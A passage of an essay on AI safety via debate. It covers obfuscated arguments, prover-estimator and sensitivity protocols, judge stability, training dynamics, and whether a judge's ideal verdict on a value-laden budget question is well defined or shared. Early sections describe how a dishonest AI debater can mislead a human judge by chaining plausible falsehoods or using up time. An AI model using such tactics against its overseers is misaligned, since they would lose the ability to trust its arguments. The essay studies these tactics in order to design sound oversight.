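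RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor RSA-2048, which is far too hard. The dishonest debater can keep splitting whichever claim is challenged into smaller ones, and almost every small claim the judge checks will be true.

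Barnes and Christiano think the judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form, so they don't expect this trick to defeat debate. They worry more about the physics debates, where they saw no obvious way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports their answer, then looks for another such claim to support the first, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the wrong answer.

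A moral argument could have the same problem. Suppose Alice argues in forty steps from a principle about rights to the conclusion that the treatments should be funded, and each step has an independent 98% chance of matching what the official would accept on reflection. The chance that all forty match is about 45%. Bob can say there is probably a mistake somewhere, but any step he picks will most likely look fine.

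Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if checking it at random would probably expose a flaw if there were one. The argument has to be either short enough to check or robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

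1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her case into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims to continue with. She says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down further.
4. This continues until a claim is simple enough for the human judge to decide.

Alice earns points during the debate for exposing errors in Bob's probabilities, but only if she correctly says whether they are too high or too low. Suppose she makes ten claims and one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Any claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities without much more computation than Alice uses, if she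 makes only a few claims at each step. Their bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per step. This factor is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten.

The protocol makes winning harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can also give low probabilities to true claims. She can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. This resembles a Lipschitz condition, which limits how quickly an output can change when its inputs change. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

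A low ρ means the argument is robust. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of its n claims to be true, one false claim defeats it, so ρ is n. Bob can beat a false argument even if it isn't stable. But the protocol also rejects unstable true arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

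*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. If Bob can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If her overall answer is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim at each level, even if he doesn't know which claims are false. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he catches her in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so the debate has to be run many times.

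The same paper proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, like the oracle O in M^O(x). All earlier theoretical work on debate treated it this way. So if the only good arguments about the budget are unstable, new debate rules won't help much unless they use some knowledge of how the official thinks.

### Whether value judgements are stable enough

These papers mostly illustrate stability with factual questions, such as whether code works or what the scientific literature shows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural condition whenever human judgements are imprecise, because we should be suspicious of an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. Judgements about values are imprecise, but whether an argument about values is stable depends on how the considerations combine.

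The argument can be quite stable if the official weighs many considerations and they clearly favour one side. Say there are twelve considerations of equal weight and eight favour the treatments. Two of those eight would have to be wrong before the treatments lost their majority, so ρ is 4, as in the drug example.

If the split is seven to six instead, one mistake reverses the result, and ρ is 7. When a value-laden question is difficult, it is often because the considerations are nearly balanced, so debate may be least reliable for the questions on which people most want help. If the best argument for each option is too unstable, the protocol will reject both. Rejecting both is reasonable on a factual question, where the official can wait for better evidence. But an idealised official might have a narrow, settled preference for the treatments, and a debate that rejects every argument for them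 has failed to find it.

Suppose the verdict depends on a single consideration, whether any amount of allergy relief can outweigh a death. Mistakes about anything else make no difference, so ρ is 1, and the argument is as stable as it can be. The debaters know where to focus, and the official can answer the decisive question directly. However, the verdict is only as good as that answer, and the official may answer differently depending on whether someone asks for a principle or a number.

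The situation is much worse if many considerations could each be decisive. If the official will fund the treatments only when none of ten possible moral objections applies, Alice has to be right about all ten, and ρ is 10.

Kovařík and Carey use a Lipschitz condition differently. In their version, the most important feature can account for up to half of the possible variation in the answer, the next for up to a quarter, and so on. Small changes in a feature can have only proportionally small effects. Each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, so the judge learns its value gradually. If each side makes N statements, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, the maximum error is 1/8 after nine statements per side and 1/32 after twenty-five.

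An official who gives deaths a very large but finite weight could meet this condition, but one who thinks that any risk of death outweighs any amount of relief could not, because the verdict changes abruptly as soon as the risk rises above zero. Yet an argument that relies only on this rule has ρ = 1 if the debaters treat "does this option involve a risk of death?" as a yes-or-no claim. So stability depends partly on how the debaters break down the question, as well as on the official's values.

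Another 2026 paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the correct answer, and finds that this number can be remarkably small. So reading time may not be the main obstacle for the official. But the result concerns questions with a definite yes-or-no answer for every input, so applying it to the budget assumes that the official's ideal verdict is already fixed. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to evaluate. For example, the official might take years to decide whether they agree that a death matters more than 30,000 seasons of allergies, even if they can read the claim in a moment.

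Most of this theory covers how the debaters should play the game, with little on how they would learn to play it. In training, they have to learn from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this process. The debaters start with a set of possible judges and don't know which one they face. After each debate, they see the verdict but not the true answer.

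Lechner and colleagues find that a few bad verdicts can lead to many more mistakes. For any number d, they construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always reliable. But if the judge gets k debates wrong, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers, the number of extra mistakes is closer to k. So if the official is tired or careless in a few training debates about values, the debaters could learn many wrong answers. Without an answer key, the bad verdicts would be hard to find and remove.

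They also construct a problem on which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Real questions may be much easier to learn than these worst cases. But the worst cases show that even if honesty is the best strategy against a given judge, training two debaters to compete may not be the best way to find that strategy.

### A judge who stops changing their mind

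Irving and colleagues suggest testing debate without knowing the correct answer, by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. By the end of the debate, further arguments should no longer change the judge's mind. If every new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working.

If the official's support for the treatments goes from 0.7 to 0.4, then to 0.65, then to 0.35, the verdict depends on when the debate stops. The official's ideal verdict doesn't depend on that, so even if the debate happened to stop at the right answer, the city would have no reason to rely on it. The city can trust the verdict only if the official's opinion has settled.

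Passing this test isn't sufficient, though. Kovařík and Carey give an example in which the judge must decide whether an odd number of features on a list have the value 1. If the judge thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, odd and even remain equally likely until the judge has seen every feature. A judge who runs out of time before then will have stayed at 0.5 throughout, which passes the test perfectly, but the right answer is either 0 or 1. If the judge instead expects nearly all the features to be 0, each new 1 makes them switch confidently from one side to the other. Only the judge's expectations differ between the two cases.

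An official could also settle on an answer out of impatience, or because Bob can't point to a flaw in an obfuscated argument. Kovařík and Carey describe how a dishonest debater can use up time by raising an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend a turn explaining away. If this continues until the debate ends, the judge may fall back on their first impression.

Another check is to repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the official ends at 0.6 when Alice speaks last and at 0.4 when Bob does, at least one result must be 0.1 or more away from the official's ideal level of support. Kovařík and Carey recommend treating a large difference as a warning sign, since it suggests that the debate is far from tracking the truth. But a small difference is only weak reassurance. In the odd-or-even example with equally likely features, the judge stays at 0.5 in either order. An official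 who would change their mind only after a year of talking to patients could also pass both tests, if neither debater can convey what the official would learn in that year.

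## Whether a judge has one settled answer to a value-laden question

A debate can find the official's ideal verdict only if the official has one, and Irving and Askell weren't sure that real people do. For one person and one question, a well-defined verdict seems to require three things:

1. The official's verdict settles, meaning that after enough reflection it stops changing.
2. It settles on the same answer whatever order the considerations come in.
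3. It settles on the same answer under every reasonable idealisation, whether that is one long thinker, a tree of copies or something else.

Let E(I, π) be the verdict the official settles on under idealisation I when the considerations arrive in order π. Settling means that E(I, π) exists. Order independence means that, for a given I, E(I, π) is the same for every π. Robustness means that it is also the same for every reasonable I.

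These conditions apply only to the official's verdict. Suppose one path of reflection would lead the official to believe in a right to medical care, and another to add up costs and benefits. If the official would fund the treatments either way, the verdict on the budget is well defined even though their moral outlook isn't.

A judge may not settle on one answer. Rawls allowed that further examination could upset a reflective equilibrium, so someone can be in equilibrium in his sense one year and out of it the next. The endorsement target requires a final state, which the official may never reach if there is always another new argument to hear. Even two arguments can cause problems.

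### Two arguments and two stable answers

Suppose the official's support for the treatments starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument P favors the treatments because a city should not abandon people it could rescue. The official accepts P only if their support is at least 0.4, and accepting it moves their support halfway from its current level to 0.9. Argument Q favors the allergy relief because the city already trades a few lives for many small conveniences. The official accepts Q only if their support for the treatments is at most 0.6, and accepting it moves that support halfway to 0.1.

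If P comes first, support rises to 0.7. This is above 0.6, so Q has no effect. Each time the official thinks about P again, support rises, to 0.8, then 0.85, and eventually almost to 0.9. If Q comes first, support falls to 0.3, P has no effect, and further thought lowers support towards 0.1. Both end points are stable, and they give opposite verdicts, even though in both cases the official has heard both arguments and can go over them as often as they like.

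Irving and colleagues suggested checking whether further arguments still change the judge's mind. This official passes that test at both 0.9 and 0.1.

The order matters only if the official starts between 0.4 and 0.6. Anyone who starts below 0.4 ends up near 0.1, and anyone who starts above 0.6 ends up near 0.9. So an official with a clear initial leaning has a well-defined verdict in this example, but only because reflection confirms what they already thought.

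Even if the thresholds are biases, and an ideal official would be equally open to an argument whatever they currently believed, the result of removing them depends on how the official then reflects. An official who keeps alternating between P and Q never settles, and their support ends up swinging between about 0.63 after P and 0.37 after Q. If they instead consider each argument once and stop, their support is 0.6 if P comes last and 0.4 if Q does. If they consider both at once and average the two effects, their support stays at 0.5.

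Many arguments lead to the same conclusion in any order. In the holiday debate, someone who knows about both the late passport and the expedited service will choose Bali whichever they learned first, because the expedited service solves the problem of the late passport. P and Q are different because each changes what the official is willing to accept next. Whether real moral arguments do this is an empirical question.

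### Order effects in people trained to reflect

Moral philosophers are a good group to test, since they have spent years practising something like the reflection that the endorsement target describes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. The order affected the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

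The best-known cases involve a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a person in front of it. A follow-up paper, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), explains that people in the earlier study were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they saw the push case first. The order affected judgements about the switch more than those about the push.

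The effect on principles is more worrying for the endorsement target than the effect on cases. In reflective equilibrium, principles are supposed to help correct unreliable judgements about cases. If the order of the cases also influences the principles, two orders could produce two different sets of judgements and principles that each fit together well. The evidence that order influences principles is mixed. Among philosophers, the order of matching cases affected support for the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than as a side effect. It didn't affect support for the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman call these results tentative.

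The participants in the 2015 study were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialised in ethics. Everyone rated two trolley cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half the participants were told to think about arguments on both sides, and about how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

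Participants also chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. A second version described the same outcomes by how many people would die. People tend to choose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Each participant saw one wording for the disease and the other for a similar choice about a nuclear accident.

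Philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The reflection instructions and the delay didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew these kinds of cases, said they were experts on them, or said they already had a stable opinion.

Fifteen seconds is much too short for ideal reflection. The study also compared groups, so if 60% of one group and 50% of another chose the gamble, the wording might have changed the answers of only a tenth of the people, and the rest might have had settled views. The study therefore doesn't show that most philosophers lack a well-defined verdict, but it does show that expertise, a feeling of certainty and a reminder to consider other descriptions aren't enough to identify those who have one.

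More reflection would probably remove some of the inconsistency. Most people who saw both descriptions of the disease side by side would agree that they should give the same answer to both. But they could do that by choosing the certain option both times or the gamble both times, and which one they choose may depend on which description they saw first.

The basic finding has held up. The 2015 study was partly an attempt to replicate the 2012 one, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, says that further work has confirmed the order effects in philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than students did. But they mention evidence that philosophers do better than other people on short reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate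 students are better at evaluating arguments. Skill at argument may therefore help less with order effects than one would hope.

### Whether there is an inner answer to uncover

Researchers have also tested whether people have firm moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

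Some of these people may have misread the page or not cared much about the issue. A careful city official who has spent months on the health budget would probably notice a reversed answer. Still, the experiment suggests that being able to defend a view is weak evidence that someone held it all along. Defending a view can also help to create it. In a later study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), people who had accepted a false account of their own answers shifted towards it, and some of the shift remained a week later.

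The economist Robert Sugden has a more general objection, which Irving and Askell quote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. He denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". He was criticizing economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the consistent preferences underneath. Sugden argues that there may be no such preferences, because people form preferences through psychological processes, and removing everything that looks like an error may not leave a complete set.

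An official might choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. We can remove the influence of the wording, but that doesn't reveal what the official really prefers. They may never have had an attitude to risk that was independent of the description.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks ideal reflection uncovers a hidden answer, but the endorsement target does not require one. Few people have memorized the product of 37 and 48, yet anyone who works it out correctly will get 1,776, whichever digits they start with. Similarly, the official could construct an answer by reflecting, and the verdict would be well defined if every reasonable way of constructing it gave the same answer. The rules of arithmetic guarantee this kind of agreement, but Sugden's objection means that nobody can assume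 a similar guarantee for values just because the official feels there is an answer to find.

### Several equilibria from the same starting point

Path dependence can arise without a bias or a trick. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a computer model of a person who adjusts judgements and principles until they fit together. A topic is a fixed list of sentences, some of which imply others. The person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and their theory is a set of principles. Commitments and theory roughly follow the distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where judgements express a person's moral outlook and principles are candidate representations of it.

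The model scores each combination of commitments and theory by

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is higher when the person keeps more of their initial commitments. The score weights these three measures, and the weights add up to 1. The person repeatedly picks the best theory for their current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always ends, since there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score.

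In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, the person starts with five commitments that fit two incompatible principles equally well. Their example uses abstract sentences, but the health budget version here has the same structure. The official starts out accepting every judgement in the first column. The other columns show what each principle implies about those judgements.

| Official's initial judgement | "Saving lives comes before any minor benefit" | "Choose the largest total benefit" |
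|---|---|---|
| Keep an ambulance station open instead of improving a park | Accept | No implication |
| Fund the treatments | Accept | Reject |
| Pay for a cheap vaccine that prevents many deaths | Accept | Accept |
| Raise a speed limit at the cost of a few lives | Reject | Accept |
| Among equally minor complaints, treat the most common one first | No implication | Accept |

Each principle supports three of the five judgements, contradicts one and does not bear on the other. The official can reach either of two equally good end points. In one, they put saving lives first, fund the treatments and change their mind about the speed limit. In the other, they maximise total benefit, keep their view of the speed limit and choose the allergy relief. In both, the final commitments match the theory exactly.

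The official's first attempt at a theory decides between them. The best option is one of the two principles plus the judgement that principle doesn't cover. Both versions score the same, so the program picks one at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, it picks the equivalent of total benefit plus the ambulance station, then drops the ambulance station to make the theory simpler, and stops. Had it started with the other principle, the official would have funded the treatments. A real official might start with whichever principle they had read about most recently.

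A small change in the starting point removes the tie. If the official had opposed the higher speed limit from the beginning, there would be a single best end point, in which they fund the treatments. So whether someone has a well-defined verdict on the health budget can depend on what they think about road safety.

Such ties seem fairly common in the model, though far from universal. Later simulations used 26,000 random starting points, on topics of seven sentences and their negations. From 13,621 of these, the process reached at least one equilibrium with the highest possible score and a theory that exactly matched the commitments. About 77% of that group could reach only one. In the other 23%, the choice between equally good steps could lead the same person to different equilibria. Different equilibria can still agree about a particular question, so the share of questions without a well-defined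 verdict would be lower. But real moral topics involve far more than seven sentences, which gives ties more chances to arise.

A stable state is not always the best one available. When Beisbart and colleagues ran their example from 500 random starting points, 95% of the runs ended with the highest score. The other 5% stopped at a lower score because no change to the theory alone or the commitments alone would have raised it. A judge in that position has stopped changing their mind, but could still do better by changing both at once.

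The results also depend on the weights. More weight on faithfulness makes the person more conservative, while more weight on systematicity makes them more willing to give up awkward judgements. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the right weights come from the method itself, depend on the topic, or are up to the person reflecting. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depends so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they could not draw a general conclusion about how well it performs. The proof that reflection ends therefore does not settle whether other reasonable weights would have led to a different result.

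### Choosing the idealisation

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. According to ideal-adviser accounts, what is good for a person, or what they have reason to do, depends on what an idealised version of them would want. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, although he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie with full knowledge of his body and circumstances would want him to drink clear fluids instead. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly held that we have reason to do what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do in our actual situation.

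Lonnie's case works well because he already wants to feel better, and the idealised Lonnie just knows how. Any reasonable way of informing him would lead to the same advice. The survival question in the health budget is similar. But if the official is torn between preventing deaths and relieving a great many people, they can't decide which goal to choose just by learning how to achieve each one.

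David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) challenges the idea that one person could have all the relevant information at once. To compare two lives properly, you may need to know what each is like from the inside, but if you live them one after the other, the first changes how you experience the second. Suppose the official spends a year as a patient who nearly dies, and then a year with severe allergies. Unlike most allergy sufferers, they would experience the allergies knowing how much worse things can be. They could instead forget each year before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but there may be no single answer to how someone would react to several lives' worth of memories arriving together.

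Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that someone who could fully appreciate every kind of life might have to be very unlike the original person, because different character traits make different facts vivid. It is then unclear why the original person should care what this other person wants.

Railton and Smith partly answer this, because they treat the idealised person as an adviser rather than someone to imitate. Smith discusses a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he tries to shake hands. A perfectly calm version of him would shake hands, but would advise the real player to leave the court. An adviser can therefore be very different from the person and still give advice that suits them. The official could accept advice from someone with much wider experience, just as people accept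 advice from doctors.

That deals with much of Rosati's worry about strangeness, but it doesn't help when two equally qualified advisers disagree. Suppose the version of the official who lived as a patient first recommends the treatments, and the version who lived with allergies first recommends the relief. Both are giving sincere advice to the same person. Railton could say that the adviser's wishes depend on facts about the person's constitution and circumstances, as Lonnie's depend on his dehydration, and that an adviser who ignored those facts would be mistaken. This reply is convincing when there are such facts, but it is unclear whether the official's present psychology already favours one side of the budget question. Smith expected fully rational people to converge, and accepted that his account depended on this convergence.

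David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why we should idealise at all. Someone with a good watch and good eyesight is a good person to ask for the time because they are more likely to be right about a fact that doesn't depend on them. If there is a fact about the best use of the health money, we can likewise justify calm, informed reflection as a reliable way to find it, but then we are using the truth target. If the ideal verdict is what makes an answer correct, we can't choose the conditions of reflection by how reliably they lead to correct answers.

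Defenders of the endorsement target can instead argue that removing tiredness and false beliefs respects the official's own standards, because the official already regrets decisions they made while tired or misinformed and wants to avoid more of them. This reason applies whether or not there is an independent fact to find. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how much the roles of idealisation can differ. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism, which bases a person's good on their own attitudes, does require idealising those attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

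Appealing to the official's own standards works best when those standards are clear, and they often aren't. The official may want to be both less emotional about individual patients and more compassionate. Ideal reflection that favours detachment could lead to the allergy relief, while ideal reflection that favours compassion could lead to the treatments. If the official has conflicting views about how to reflect, telling them to reflect in the way they prefer won't resolve the conflict.

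We could instead ask which way of reflecting the official would endorse after ideal reflection, but this test is circular and too easy to pass. Suppose a moving memoir by a surgeon would make the official care about almost nothing except preventing deaths. Afterward, they would be glad they had read it and would say that ideal reflection should include it. An official who had read an equally moving book about chronic illness might say the same about that book. Brainwashing could produce similar gratitude. So someone's approval of the process that shaped their values doesn't show that the process was good.

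Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either. The official could have ten advisers review each step for a year, but someone could still ask why not a hundred advisers or a century, and who reviews the advisers. It wouldn't matter where we stopped if all the longer processes gave the same verdict, but so far we can only hope for this robustness to the idealisation.

These arguments don't show that robustness always fails. On many questions, only a very strange idealisation would change the official's mind. For example, no plausible amount of reading or advice would lead them to spend the whole health budget on a statue. The objections are strongest where the official's own values conflict. There, someone has to choose an idealisation for reasons that the official's ideal verdict can't provide.

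### When the paths disagree

A defender of the endorsement target can allow that some questions may have no ideal verdict. An answer would then count as the official's ideal verdict only if every reasonable path of reflection led to it. If some paths lead to the treatments and others to the allergy relief, the question is unsettled for this official, and a confident verdict from the debate would be a mistake.

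Reflection can rule out many options even when it doesn't settle the question. The official rejects the statue on every path. If the official also concludes on every path that the city shouldn't divide the money equally, because half the sum would be too little for either programme to work, then reflection supports giving all the money to either programme and rules out splitting it.

Debaters would need some way to show that a question is unsettled. They can already win by justifying a plea of ignorance, and they could win by justifying an answer of "unsettled" in the same way. Suppose Alice answers "the treatments" and Bob answers "unsettled". Bob has to describe two paths that lead the official to different verdicts, such as hearing P first and hearing Q first. Alice can reply that one of them involves a mistake. If the official would be embarrassed to learn that they had dismissed P only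 because they heard Q first, that path isn't reasonable, and Bob has to find another. If the official stands by both paths, Bob should win.

If both debaters know that the question is unsettled, both can say so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows ties and points out that strong debaters should tie often if honesty is the winning strategy, since a debater who disagreed with a true statement would lose.

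How well this works depends on which paths count as reasonable. If the standard is too loose, Bob can nearly always find an eccentric path that ends differently, so "unsettled" is nearly always the safe answer. A standard that is too strict lets Alice dismiss every inconvenient path as biased. Requiring agreement on, say, 95% of paths would stop one odd path from blocking a verdict, but then someone has to decide how to count paths. Bob also can only describe a year of talking to patients, and the official has to guess in a few minutes how that year would change their own answer, so they could misjudge whether the question is settled as easily as the question itself.

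Once the official accepts that a question is unsettled, someone still has to decide what to do. Irving and Askell count an AI system as aligned if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that work out acceptably either way. They admit that this isn't always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right even without knowing which is better. But they think that for long-term safety, doing nothing or waiting to gather more information is usually a safe fallback. It may not be the best choice, but they hope it is safe because it leaves people where they would have been without a powerful AI system.

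Leaving the health budget unspent would be a poor fallback, because five people would die and 200,000 would go without relief. Every path of reflection might agree that this is worse than either programme. Without an AI system, the city would decide in its usual way, perhaps by a council vote. So the better fallback is for the AI system to report that the question is unsettled, explain which considerations divide the paths, and leave the decision to the people who would otherwise have made it. They may still choose badly, but nobody will be able to claim that their choice was the answer debate had found.

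If the paths lead to different answers because nobody knows how well the treatments work, waiting for another year of trials could lead both to the same answer. But if the answers differ because P and Q each make the official less receptive to the other, another year of thought will just take the official down one of the two paths. The official may then feel certain, and an observer who saw only that year could easily conclude that the question had been settled all along.

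## Whether different judges would reach the same verdict

Even if every judge has one settled verdict on the health budget, two judges may have different ones. Suppose the city could ask either of two officials, Ruth or Sam, to judge the debate. After ideal reflection, Ruth would fund the treatments and Sam would fund the allergy relief. A debate that meets the endorsement target perfectly will recommend the treatments if Ruth judges and the relief if Sam does, even with the same debaters, evidence and rules.

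Judges converge if they would all settle on the same answer after ideal reflection. If they converge and the debate works, the city will get the same verdict whichever official it picks as judge.

### Three sources of disagreement

Ruth and Sam might disagree today because they have different information. Ruth has read a five-year follow-up of the treatment trials, and Sam has seen only the results after one year. They might also disagree because one of them has made a reasoning error. Sam may react to 200,000 allergy sufferers much as he would to 20,000, since most people find it hard to feel the difference. Or the two officials may have different starting values. Even if they accepted all the same figures and inferences, Ruth might hold that no amount of relief makes up for a death, while Sam holds that a season of relief for 30,000 people makes up for one.

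Ideal reflection, by definition, removes differences in information and reasoning between judges. The definition doesn't require judges to start with the same values, and philosophers disagree about whether reflection would lead them to the same values.

In practice, it is hard to tell which source caused a disagreement. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried during fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, which he discusses in *Ethical Theory* (1959). Hopi children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds usually died, and the adults he spoke to didn't object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or receive a reward after death. He found none and concluded that he and the Hopi disagreed about values. Michele Moody-Adams later objected that it is very difficult to establish that people from two cultures understand a situation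 the same way.

A debate can partly show why two judges disagree. If Sam changes his mind when Alice quotes the five-year follow-up, he and Ruth had different information. If they still disagree after the debaters have run out of facts to add and errors to point out, a difference in values becomes more likely. But debate could also make reasoning errors worse. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that debate may amplify the judge's existing tendencies. A judge who drops a bias when it is pointed out would improve, while one who likes having it confirmed would become more biased. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition. If they are right, two judges with identical values could disagree more after a debate than before it.

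### Reasons to expect convergence

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* that fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to happen in the same circumstances. When two people disagree about what someone has reason to do, they usually treat it as a disagreement about a single subject and try to persuade each other. Smith thinks this makes sense only if fully rational people would converge. He adds that moral argument has already produced wide agreement, for example about slavery. He thinks disagreements that look permanent often have explanations that don't count against convergence, such as one side taking its views from a religious authority instead of thinking freely with other people.

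The way people argue shows that they hope to agree, but that hope could be mistaken. The historical cases are better evidence, though hard to interpret. Defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so some of the later agreement came from better information. Wars, laws and schools also changed opinions by means other than reflection. Ruth and Sam have no comparable false belief to give up.

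Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI system. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act on these wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Yudkowsky wanted the system to consider how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes were, how much they contradicted themselves, and how far they were from what people want now. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action through disagreement than to prompt one through agreement.

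Yudkowsky's proposal needed people's extrapolated views to converge on some questions, but not all. If the extrapolated Ruth and the extrapolated Sam disagree about the health budget, the proposal gives the system no instruction on it. But a single judge in a debate always picks a winner unless the rules allow a tie, so nobody would notice if a different judge would have chosen the other side.

The phrase "grown up farther together" also affects whether judges would agree. If Ruth and Sam spent a century discussing the budget with each other, they might agree on points they would have disagreed on after a century of thinking alone. But Ruth's ideal verdict would then depend partly on Sam and everyone else in the conversation. A judge's endorsement target may therefore differ depending on whether the judge reflects alone or with others.

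### Reasons to expect lasting disagreement

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a form of ideal reflection in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant information. Suppose Sam dislikes spending on hospitals because of a frightening stay in one as a child. That dislike might fade as he thinks about what hospitals are like now. But people differ in temperament and upbringing, and some of the resulting differences in what they want could survive any amount of information. Brandt also doubted that making moral convictions consistent was enough to justify them, since a person can make prejudices consistent too.

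Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make a related point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. This person could find principles that fit the belief and reach a perfectly good equilibrium. A defender of convergence can reply that ideal reflection also includes hearing every argument, which might change the person's mind. But if the person rejects the premises of those arguments, they can consistently reject the conclusions too. Ordinary differences between officials could persist in the same way.

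Sharon Street accepts that people's reasons can diverge. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values together with the facts. She considers a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who values torturing people for its own sake and has made no error of fact or logic. Her view implies that he has reason to torture people, although she thinks real humans are very unlikely to be like this. Shared biology and similar lives may give people similar starting values, so Ruth and Sam should differ much less from each other than either does from this Caligula, but even a small difference can reverse a close decision.

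Irving and Askell expect disagreements between individuals and between cultures to remain at reflective equilibrium, and they think no learned model of human values will apply everywhere. They don't argue for this view at length, so it is not decisive evidence that judges would diverge, but it shows that the endorsement target never depended on universal agreement.

Present agreement may also be a poor guide to what people would agree on after reflection. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people with different ultimate aims often want the same things for now, such as health, safety and money. As a society grows richer and more capable, its members can pursue the aims they don't share, so their differences matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt that most people will come to share and act on the best moral views by default.

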